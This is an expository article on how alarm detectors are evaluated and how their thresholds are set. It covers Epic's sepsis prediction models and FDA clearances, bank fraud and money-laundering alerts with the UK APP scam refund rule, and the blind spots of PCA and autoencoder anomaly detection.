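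A third group, patients with sepsis whom both the doctors and the software missed, is harder to count. The definition requires cultures and antibiotics, so it includes only patients whom doctors suspected of having an infection and treated. Patients missed by both were therefore recorded as correct all-clears. The true miss rate is probably higher than the measured one, but finding out how much higher would require reviewing the records of patients who raised no suspicion.

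The way sepsis was labeled may also have made version 2 look more accurate than it is. Doctors saw its alerts during the study, and an alert might prompt the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as septic. Version 1 was silent, so it had no such advantage. But Wong and colleagues point out that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, and that all four systems had already been using version 1's alerts. Results from Boston are also somewhat reassuring. Dutta and colleagues hid the scores from doctors there and found an AUROC of 0.89 and, at 60% sensitivity, a precision of 20%, both within the range of the four systems.

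### Was the simple model the problem?

Epic changed several other things when it switched from logistic regression to boosted trees, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the trees alone. Trees may have helped, since they can represent combinations of measurements that a weighted sum cannot.

For version 2, Epic revised the predictors after critics objected to including antibiotics. Epic also changed the label, training version 2 on the Sepsis-3 definition. This probably favours version 2 in the comparison, because Wong and colleagues scored both versions against Sepsis-3. Each hospital also tuned version 2 on its own patients, while version 1 used the same fixed weights at every hospital.

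The definition of sepsis can greatly affect a model's measured accuracy. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan's 2021 study, which used a definition based on US quality-reporting rules, but 0.83 in a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, which used billing codes. The model was the same in both studies, but the hospitals differed, so the definition can't be credited with the whole difference. Still, the difference of 0.20 is larger than the improvement from version 1 to version 2, where the lowest AUROC rose by 0.17 and the highest by 0.08.

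Local tuning seems the least likely explanation. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without local tuning at three hospitals near Boston and still found an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted one result per hospital stay. This is weak evidence because they did not test a tuned version on the same patients. They think tuning would have helped.

To find out how much of version 2's improvement came from the trees, someone could train a penalised logistic regression on the same predictors, with Sepsis-3 labels and the same local records, and compare it with the trees on new patients. Wong and colleagues did not set out to do this, so their study does not show how much the trees contributed. It is good evidence, however, that a hospital still using version 1 would get fewer false alarms from version 2.

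### Counting patients or predictions

Epic's software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets several hundred. Evaluators can use these scores to measure the detector's performance in two ways, which can give very different results.

A patient-level evaluation uses one score per hospital stay. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. A prediction-level evaluation tests scores throughout the stay. Every hour from the second hour onward, they took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight.

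The patient-level and prediction-level analyses used the same 31,951 hospital stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.86 at the patient level and 0.62 at the prediction level. Precision was 14.5% at the patient level, or about six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% at the prediction level, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on the second day, again on the fourth, and once more six hours before sepsis begins on the ninth. The patient-level method counts one success and ignores the first two alerts, even though the doctor received them as false alarms. The method also favours the detector because patients without sepsis tend to leave sooner. In this study their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for septic patients, so the detector had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

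Wong and colleagues' patient-level figures are more lenient still, because any alert before onset counts as a success, however early. At Oregon, a quarter of the successful first alerts came more than 81 hours before the sepsis. Some of those may have been early warnings, but a doctor who examined the patient and found nothing would reasonably have called them false. In Wong and colleagues' analysis, staff had to deal with four to eight alerts for each case caught over the whole stay, 21 to 35 if sepsis had to follow within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 if it had to follow within four.

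The older results have the same ambiguity. For version 1, Papareddy and colleagues list about 109 alerts per true case and cite the 2021 study, in which roughly one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. These figures are compatible only if the first counts repeated alerts and the second counts patients.

The prediction-level result also has problems. Tuttle and colleagues calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results. This compares patients who have been in hospital for equally long, so the fact that most sepsis begins early doesn't raise the model's score. This may partly explain why their 0.62 is so far below the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found over the same eight-hour horizon, though Dutta and colleagues had also trained the model locally.

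The right method depends on what an alert does. If it adds a patient to a watchlist that a team reviews once a day, it is fair to score the detector once per stay. If each alert interrupts a doctor, each one should be judged on whether it justified the interruption.

Many hospitals mute further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which mutes the later, correct one. The figure may understate how useful the alerts are on the ward, since a nurse who has seen the first alert may still be watching the patient. Wong and colleagues found that muting greatly reduced the number of alerts but left precision low.

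### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. They scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis in official or scientific use. They had trained the model on the first, Sepsis-3. SEP-1, the basis for US hospital quality reporting, combines signs of inflammation with organ damage. The Adult Sepsis Event, which US public-health officials use for surveillance, requires organ damage and a sustained course of antibiotics. The table's precision and warning times are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against false alarms.

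| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Precision | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Two hospitals could correctly report AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 for the same model on the same patients if they defined sepsis differently. The definition under which the model performs best also depends on the measure. Its AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but fewer than half as many patients meet that definition as meet Sepsis-3, so more of the alarms count as false.

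The mix of patients matters at least as much as the definition of sepsis. In 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. It is fairly easy to score patients with minor problems below those who are seriously ill. Among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A threshold of 18 caught 69% of the septic patients in this group but flagged 36% of the whole group.

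This could also explain some of the variation between the four hospital systems in Wong and colleagues' study. The AUROC was 0.90 or more at Emory and MetroHealth, where the median visit lasted about five hours, and lower at Michigan and Oregon, where the median visit lasted about a day. Wong and colleagues also say that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins in hospital than when patients already have it on arrival. Under either explanation, the model would probably be weakest on the wards and in intensive care, among patients who are already very ill.

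Precision in Boston never exceeded 50%, even at the highest thresholds. The alerts may still be useful if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues similarly found that the model was better than both treating everyone and treating nobody only if a false alarm did little harm. That may be true of an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside, but it probably isn't true of one that starts antibiotics automatically.

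### Do sepsis alerts save lives?

An alert can save a life only if it arrives before the doctor has acted and leads to earlier treatment. Version 2 seems better than version 1 at alerting before the doctor acts. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order.

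The Boston results are less clear. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before doctors recognised sepsis, which fits their figures for cultures and antibiotics. But before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A precision-based measure rose at the same time, so the drop may partly reflect a change in which patients remained in the analysis.

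To estimate the benefit roughly, suppose that 10% of septic patients die, about the rate in the four systems, and that each hour of delay raises that risk by a relative 4%. Treating a patient three hours sooner then lowers the risk of death by about 1.2 percentage points, which is one life saved for every 83 septic patients caught. At the Boston threshold of 9, staff have to assess 8.7 flagged patients to find one with sepsis, so they would assess about 700 for each life saved. The real number is probably higher, because doctors will already be treating some of these patients when the alert arrives. Checking 700 patients at the bedside may well be worthwhile to save one life, but giving them all antibiotics would be harder to justify.

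The strongest evidence on deaths comes from the SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the trial's protocol, describes a stepped-wedge design. The software calculated alerts on every ward, but at first nobody could see them. Every two months, the researchers made the alerts visible on five more randomly chosen wards. This let them compare patients whose alerts were visible with those whose alerts were hidden.

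The trial included 60,055 patients. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible. Patients with a visible alert were also more likely to have a lactate test and receive intravenous fluids, as one would expect if the alerts changed their care. The design has a weakness because visible alerts were concentrated in the later months. The analysis therefore has to separate their effect from everything else that changed during the trial, which covered most of the first 18 months of the Covid pandemic.

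The detector in SCREEN was far simpler than either Epic model. It used qSOFA, a checklist that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. Wong and colleagues consider version 2 more accurate than qSOFA. But SCREEN sent each alert to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and required both the nurse and a doctor to acknowledge it in the record. The trial compared the detector plus this procedure with no alert, so we can't tell how much the acknowledgement contributed, or whether a better detector would have saved more people. The trial shows that a crude detector can be useful when staff have to acknowledge its alerts. Earlier randomised trials of sepsis screening were small and had mixed results.

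The evidence for more elaborate detectors is weaker. A 2022 study of one of them, Johns Hopkins University's Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five US hospitals. Septic patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. But Papareddy and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison group without TREWS. Doctors may respond faster on a quiet ward, or to a patient whose illness is easy to recognise and treat, and those patients might have done better anyway. Papareddy and colleagues also report criticism that the analysis left out false detections and patients who were already on antibiotics, which makes it a poor guide to the harm from needless alerts.

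Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues doubt this result because the study identified sepsis by billing codes, and a hospital that is paying more attention to sepsis will record more mild cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die in the first year. In the second year, 20 patients die again, but staff also record 63 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive. The odds of death would fall by 44% even if the alerts saved nobody.

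Papareddy and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which automated warning systems reduced hospital deaths, but they describe these detectors' clinical impact as largely uncertain. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether version 2 affected how many patients died.

### What the US regulator requires

US law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that doctors can review the basis for the advice themselves instead of relying mainly on the software. In guidance from January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still counts software as a device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician. The FDA reasons that a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the alarm. The guidance relaxes the rules for some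 software that makes a single recommendation, but not for these alarms. It is not legally binding and its example names no product, but the description seems to fit both versions of Epic's model.

In April 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines up to 22 measurements from patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.85. Limiting the tool to suspected cases raises the base rate of sepsis, and therefore the tool's precision, but the tool cannot warn doctors about patients they do not already suspect of having sepsis.

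On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, the commercial form of TREWS (FDA, 2026). It monitors all adult patients continuously. The company tested it on 7,732 visits to four hospitals. A computer first set aside the visits with no sign of infection and organ damage, and physicians judged the rest. The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic visits, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and 10.5% of the visits without sepsis. It raised 1,895 flags, of which 11.7% were correct.

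The company had decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity had to exceed 80%. To meet that target, the device needed to catch about 198 of the 233 septic visits. It caught 13 fewer, but FDA cleared it based on its overall performance. Comparing its sensitivity with the 60% in Wong and colleagues' study also makes the device look better than it should, because a flag raised in the hours after sepsis began could count as a catch.

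This type of clearance requires the company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case the ImmunoScore. The clinical study supporting the clearance measured how well the device detects sepsis but did not compare deaths with and without the device.

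## How do banks weigh missed fraud against false alarms?

A bank can put a price on a missed fraud more easily than a hospital can on a missed case of sepsis. If a thief spends $500 on a stolen card, somebody loses $500. A false alarm means a review for the bank and a delayed payment or declined card for the customer. Banks also monitor accounts for money laundering, in which criminals move the proceeds of crime through the financial system to hide their source. A bank loses no money immediately when it misses laundering, and the miss may never be discovered, so banks set those alarms for different reasons.

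### A threshold for each payment

The general cost rule applies one cost ratio to every case. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, let the ratio depend on the size of the payment. They assume that every alarm costs the bank a fixed sum $c$, because someone has to investigate and contact the customer whether or not the payment is fraudulent. Let $p$ be the calibrated probability of fraud and $L$ the loss that an intervention would prevent. Letting the payment through costs $pL$ on average, so the bank should intervene when

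$$pL > c,\quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

This agrees with the general rule. A false alarm costs $c$, and a miss costs $L-c$ more than a catch, because the bank pays for the review even when it stops a fraud. These two costs add up to $L$.

Suppose a review costs $10 and saves the whole payment if it is fraudulent. The bank should then stop a $20 payment for review only if the probability of fraud is above 50%, but a $20,000 payment if it is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. It should never review a payment of less than $10, because the review would cost more than it could save.

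The preventable loss can differ from the amount of the payment. If half of scam victims still send the money after the bank calls them, the preventable loss averages half the payment, and both thresholds double. The loss can also be larger than the payment, since a thief may test a stolen card with a tiny purchase before a big one. In the public card dataset that Höppner and colleagues used, a third of the frauds were for less than €1.10. If a review costs €10, applying the rule to the payment amount alone would leave all of these small frauds unreviewed.

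Höppner and colleagues add that a bank could replace the fixed cost with one that reflects the customer's inconvenience. If stopping a legitimate payment does extra harm $d$, the threshold becomes

$$p > \frac{c+d}{L+d}.$$

With $40 of extra harm, the threshold rises to 83% for the $20 payment and 0.25% for the $20,000 payment.

### Frauds caught or money saved

Because fraud amounts vary so much, the detector that catches the most frauds may not save the most money. The invented example below has 90 frauds of $50 and 10 of $5,000, and each detector raises 500 alarms, which cost $10 apiece.

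| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Small frauds caught | 80 | 30 |
| Large frauds caught | 2 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 39% |
| Precision | 16% | 8% |
| Fraud prevented | $14,000 | $46,500 |
| Saving after the cost of alarms | $9,000 | $41,500 |

Detector A has twice the sensitivity and twice the precision, but detector B saves more than four times as much.

Höppner and colleagues compared four models on 31,763 payments from a large bank, 506 of them fraudulent. The models were ordinary logistic regression, ordinary boosted trees, and a version of each trained to minimise expected cost, and all four used the payment-specific threshold. The cost-trained logistic regression saved the most money but had the worst F1, the measure that combines precision and sensitivity. On the public card data, however, the cost-trained versions did better on both savings and F1.

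On the bank's data, cost-sensitive training saved an average of €0.62 per payment with logistic regression and €3.25 with trees. Höppner and colleagues point out that a bank may process over 100,000 payments a day, so small savings add up. But 1.6% of the payments in this sample were fraudulent, about nine times the share in the card data, and the saving per payment would be smaller where fraud is rarer.

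Many studies use a single cost ratio anyway. Biao (2025), in *SecureBank*, sets a miss at 50 times the cost of a false alarm and calls this "an explicit experimental assumption", so it is not evidence of what banks lose. The ratio also treats a missed fraud of €1 the same as one of €1,000. Biao trained a logistic regression on the public card data, chose the threshold with the lowest total cost on one part of the data and tested it on another. On the test data, the model caught 76 of 99 frauds and raised 31 false alarms among 56,863 legitimate payments. The total cost was 1,181 units, compared with 684 on the data used to choose the threshold. Ten extra misses account for the whole increase, which shows how uncertain a cost estimate is when it is based on about 100 frauds.

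Even an assumed cost ratio can rule out some detectors. If a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, Bougaham and Frénay's zero-miss network would cost about 21,700 units on Biao's test payments, more than four times the 4,950 units for having no detector.

### When investigators are scarce

The rule for each payment assumes that someone is free to review every alarm, but fraud teams have "only so many payments they can investigate before money goes out" (PYMNTS, *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test*, 2026). A team that can review 100 payments a day should choose the 100 with the highest expected loss, which is the probability of fraud times the preventable loss. A $200 payment with a 60% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of $120. A $20,000 payment with a 2% chance has an expected loss of $400, so the team should review it first. If some reviews take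 longer, the team should rank payments by expected loss per minute of review time.

If a detector overestimates every fraud probability by the same factor, the ranking of payments stays the same, although more of them may exceed a fixed threshold. The ranking does change if the detector overestimates only the risk of small payments, because these then move ahead of larger ones.

A bank can also use the last payment on the list to estimate the value of an extra investigator. If that payment's expected loss is $60 and a review costs $10, reviewing each of the next few payments would save about $50. A bank that keeps its team small in effect sets a higher threshold than its costs justify.

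Deadlines complicate the ranking. PYMNTS notes that transfers over Fedwire, the US central bank's system for large payments, are final once they settle. An alarm is of little use if it reaches an investigator after the money has left, so a bank has to hold the payment or review it quickly.

### Larger models at banks and payment companies

Several financial companies have recently trained large neural networks on raw payment histories so that they can adapt one model to many tasks. *CADENCE* (2026) describes two of these models. PRAGMA has up to a billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). Its developers trained it on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users, then adapted it to fraud detection, credit scoring and other tasks. Visa trained TREASURE on six billion card transactions to predict each cardholder's next transaction.

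Published results for fraud come mostly from the companies that own the models. JPMorganChase built one model to detect fraud, predict authorisations and retry failed payments. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026), it improved detection by up to 85.5% for card fraud and by 27.4% for fraud on ACH, the US network for ordinary bank transfers. These are relative gains, which are hard to interpret without knowing how much fraud was detected before. If they refer to sensitivity, a gain of 85.5% is possible only if the old model caught at most 54% of frauds, and a rise from 20% to 37% would count as an 85% improvement but still leave most frauds undetected.

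The bank's result for wire transfers is more informative. PYMNTS reports that the model found more fraudulent wires at the same alert limit, without flagging more money in total. Because the number of alerts stayed the same, catching more fraud meant raising fewer false alarms, so the gain did not come from a lower threshold.

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison, though it also concerns a company's own product. The model combines a card user's payment history, the details of the payment and the links between accounts. When its developers adapted a pretrained version to a new business, it did 34.5% better on their business metric than the same network trained from scratch. For two groups of merchants, the pretrained network did better with a quarter of the labelled examples than the other did with all of them. Both networks had the same design, so the gain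 came from pretraining rather than size. The result is useful to a bank that has many payments but few confirmed frauds.

### Who pays when a customer is tricked?

Besides stolen cards, banks face authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster persuades the customer to send the money. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) explains that the usual checks are little help here because the customer has the right password, confirms the payment and may even come to the branch in person. The detector has to find signs of manipulation instead, such as a departure from the customer's normal behaviour.

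Banks' willingness to look for those signs depends on who bears the loss. If a bank pays only a share $\lambda$ of it, the threshold that minimises the bank's own costs is

$$p > \frac{c}{\lambda L}.$$

A bank that pays nothing has no direct financial reason to intervene.

The UK changed these shares in October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, describes the old and new arrangements. In 2023, many large banks followed a voluntary code and refunded 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms refunded 17%. The firm that held the scammer's account generally paid nothing. Now payment firms must refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. A firm can deduct an excess of up to £100 or refuse a customer who did not take enough care,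 but it can do neither if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the scam. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

The table shows what this does to the threshold for a £2,000 payment, if an intervention costs £10 and always stops the scam.

| Firm | Share of loss before | Threshold before | Share now | Threshold now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender that refunded nobody | 0% | none | 50% | 1% |
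| Sender that refunded 68% | 68% | 0.74% | 50% | 1% |
| Receiver | 0% | none | 50% | 1% |

The incentive is new for receiving firms and for senders that used to refuse refunds. On this arithmetic, a sender that already refunded most victims has slightly less reason to stop a scam than before, because another firm now pays half. Splitting the loss can also discourage worthwhile checks. If the £2,000 payment has a 0.8% chance of being a scam, the expected loss is £16, which justifies a £10 check. But each firm expects to lose only £8, so neither has a financial reason to make it. Firms also care about customers' trust and the cost of handling claims, which gives them more reason to check.

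Frontier's findings mostly fit this pattern. Firms outside the old code were more likely to report a major change in their controls, and the new incentive seemed clearest for incoming payments. One such firm said its projected losses had led to a review by its chief executive. It then introduced new machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money. Firms under the old code more often described improvements they would have made anyway, though some said the rule had sped them up.

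Frontier estimates that the value of APP scams over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system, was 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the year after the rule began than in April to December 2023. The estimate adjusts for seasonal variation and counts only scams that victims reported within six months, so that recent months are comparable with earlier ones. This largely excludes scams that take longer to discover, especially investment scams.

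The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier relies partly on the pattern across firms. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without the rule, because unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. The pattern and the interviews together still make a reasonable case that the rule reduced fraud. In its summary, the PSR attributes the whole £73 million to the policy, which goes further than Frontier's conclusion that the rule was at least partly responsible.

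Some of the fraud may have moved to international APP scams, which the rule does not cover. Losses to these rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention, claims and compliance. Subtracting that from the £73 million leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If late-reported scams fell at the same rate and the rule caused the whole rise in international scams, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier thinks the true figure is positive because fraud would probably have grown without the rule, which is plausible but impossible to measure.

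Victims were better protected after the change, with firms refunding 65% of all APP losses, up from 54%. The PSR (2026) gives a higher figure of 88%, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, but Frontier explains that this measure leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. There is little sign that refunds made people careless. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, and firms rejected about 3% of claims for lack of care. Under the PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), formal consultation on changes to the policy was due to begin in December 2026.

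In the United States, victims may have to sue. PYMNTS describes a $390,000 lawsuit alleging that employees of PNC, a large US bank, missed warning signs during two transactions on consecutive days. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of alerts and reviews may shape disputes over what a bank knew before it released a payment. An alarm that nobody acts on could therefore be worse for the bank than no alarm. This gives the bank a reason to respond to its alarms, but also a less welcome reason to raise fewer of them.

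### Customers who did nothing wrong

The UK rule makes firms pay for missed fraud but not for the harm that false alarms do to customers, so a firm that counts only its own costs will tend to stop too many legitimate payments. Firms told Frontier Economics that they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, and one said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". They did not provide comparable figures for false alarms or delayed legitimate payments, so the evaluation could measure the fall in fraud but not the main harm to honest customers.

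False alarms affect some customers more than others. One firm said it concentrated on older customers with large balances and little technical experience. These customers may be more likely targets for scammers, but the firm's focus on them also means they face more false alarms. Another firm warned that holding a business payment can stop the business from paying its staff. However, the UK's financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. A third firm said that it held more payments at first but that fewer genuine ones now triggered its controls.

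Freezing an account is much worse than holding a payment, because it can cut someone off from wages and rent money. Firms freeze accounts that they suspect are receiving the proceeds of scams. A consumer organisation told Frontier about a scam victim with very limited mobility who depended on online banking and suffered when her bank froze her account. Some stakeholders worried about "debanking", where firms close accounts because they cannot tell honest customers from criminals. Frontier concluded that this risk was limited, partly because several large firms did not expect their controls to affect access much. The firms' expectations are weak evidence, since they were judging their own conduct and people who have lost their accounts may see it differently.

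The cost rule suggests a separate threshold for each response, rather than a single alarm that always triggers the same one. Suppose each response would stop a £2,000 scam. A warning that costs 20p in wasted time is worth showing when the probability of fraud is above 0.01%, and a hold that costs £10 is worthwhile above 0.5%. If freezing an account does £500 of harm to an honest customer, the probability should be above 20%.

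### Money-laundering alerts

When a bank stops a card payment, it can call the customer and often find out within minutes whether the payment was genuine. It usually never finds out whether suspected money laundering was real, because it files a suspicious activity report with the authorities, is not allowed to tell the customer, and seldom hears what happened next. Its records show what its analysts found suspicious, so a model trained on them learns to predict the analysts' opinions. Laundering that raised no alarm is recorded as normal activity, possibly until a prosecution years later, so nobody can calculate the detector's sensitivity from these records.

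In a survey for *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. If each report came from one alert, about 96% of alerts led to no report. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. Combining the two figures gives roughly one follow-up for every 600 alerts.

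The institute lobbies for banks, which want lighter duties. A report can also be useful without a follow-up call. The ABA Banking Journal, another industry publication, cites government figures that make the reports look more valuable. Over two years, more than 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution had a related bank filing. At the FBI, 16% to 40% of investigations had one, depending on the crime. These figures don't contradict the 4%, which is the share of reports that led to an inquiry rather than the share of investigations that involve a filing. US institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports and 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions in the 2024 fiscal year. With so many filings, a large share of investigations could involve one even if few filings were of much use.

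Reviewing alerts takes a lot of staff time. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, an industry survey put the average at 21.41 hours per suspicious activity report, about ten times the US government's estimate. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) calculated this average by dividing the total hours of staff who work on such reports by the number of reports filed. The figure therefore includes time spent on alerts that led to no report, which is appropriate for measuring the staff time needed to find one reportable case. At 25 alerts per report, it comes to about 50 minutes per alert.

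Banks put up with this because of how regulators judge them. A single missed launderer usually costs a bank nothing, since the money belongs to someone else, but a weak monitoring system can bring an enormous fine. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer (2018) told the US Senate on behalf of the industry that bank examiners look at procedures and at counts such as the number of alerts and reports, and do not consider the crimes a bank helps to solve. If he is right, a bank gains little by raising its alert threshold, even when nearly all the alerts this would remove are useless, because fewer alerts could look like weaker control.

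TD Bank's penalty is the clearest recent example of a fine for weak controls. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to launder money and to breaking anti-laundering rules, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. The US Justice Department said that the bank's automated monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, worth about $18.3 trillion. The unmonitored transactions included all domestic ACH transfers and most cheques. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts. A lower threshold or a larger model would not have caught payments that the detector never received. The penalty was more than four times the sum those networks moved, which makes sense as a punishment for the gaps in monitoring but not as a fine for the individual misses.

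Regulators and banks have both proposed judging banks' monitoring by its results instead of its procedures. In its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, says supervisors should consider whether a bank gives government agencies highly useful information. In April 2026 FinCEN, the US agency that collects suspicious activity reports, proposed a rule under which enforcement would generally focus on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. FinCEN also wants to protect fair access to banking. In *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), Orrick doubts that the proposal would change much, because banks' basic obligations would stay the same.

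### Rules for the models themselves

On 17 April 2026, US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on banks' models and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The new guidance covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor their models. The OCC, which regulates national banks, issued it as *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Reserve adopted the same text in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, so regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but the laws that require banks to monitor for money laundering still apply.

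The guidance covers statistical models, such as a logistic regression that scores payments, but not simple fixed rules, such as flagging every transfer above a set amount. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, so a bank that uses an AI agent to review alerts gets no direction on how to test the agent. It is less clear whether the guidance covers a network like TREASURE, which learns by predicting the next transaction but may be used only to score payments. The regulators said they would ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

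The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for their data quality, documentation and human oversight. It exempts systems used to detect financial fraud from this classification. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it probably would not cover a bank's use of fraud scores to set credit limits. The Act therefore gives more protection to someone who is refused a loan by an AI system than to someone whose account is frozen by one for suspected fraud, although EU data-protection law covers both.

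## Which anomalies can a simple detector not see?

Lowering the threshold helps little when an anomaly scores lower than most normal cases. With a simple model, one can often work out in advance which anomalies will score that low.

### Normal values in an abnormal combination

The simplest detector sets a separate limit for each measurement, so it can miss a pump that runs hot at low load. Suppose load and bearing temperature have a correlation of 0.9 in healthy pumps, and both follow a normal distribution. One pump is running 1.5 standard deviations hotter than average at a load 1.5 standard deviations below average. A temperature limit low enough to catch it would also flag 7% of healthy pumps, and a limit on load would do no better. But the pump's temperature and load are 3 standard deviations apart, which is 6.7 times the gap's standard deviation of 0.45 in healthy pumps.

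*Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a plant records its operating mode, pressure and temperature. The pressure and temperature can each be typical for that mode while their combination is unusual.

A detector that uses correlations can handle pairs of measurements like these, but some patterns involve three measurements at once. For example, a plant might have three valves, with an even number open whenever it is running normally. If the four permitted states are equally common, each valve is open half the time and the correlation between any two is zero. A fault leaves either one valve or all three open. A detector based on averages and correlations gives all eight states the same score, so it can't distinguish the four faulty states from the normal ones. An engineer who knows the rule can count the open valves, but a detector has to learn the rule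 from data.

### What a flat surface rebuilds

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses the correlations among many measurements to find the few directions in which normal data vary most. Together, these directions define a flat surface, such as a line or a plane. PCA scores a new case by its distance from the nearest point on that surface, called the reconstruction error. A linear autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job using only weighted sums, which compress the measurements into a few numbers and then expand them again.

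Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that both methods perfectly rebuild any point on the learned surface, however far it is from the normal data. Their proof follows a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp. Let the row vector $a$ hold the $n$ measurements of a case, each counted from the normal average, and let $V$ be the $n \times d$ matrix whose columns are the $d$ directions that PCA keeps. These directions are perpendicular and have length one, so $V^T V = I$. PCA rebuilds the case as

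$$\hat{a} = a\,V V^T.$$

Any point on the surface has the form $a = cV^T$, where $c$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Substituting this gives

$$\hat{a} = c\,V^T V V^T = c\,V^T = a.$$

The error is zero for every value of $c$, so a normal case at the outer edge of the data can be moved any distance outward along the surface without raising its anomaly score.

A fully trained linear autoencoder has the encoder $VC$ and the decoder $C^{-1}V^T$ for some invertible matrix $C$. $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel, which leaves the same formula. Adding more linear layers changes nothing, because a product of matrices is still one matrix.

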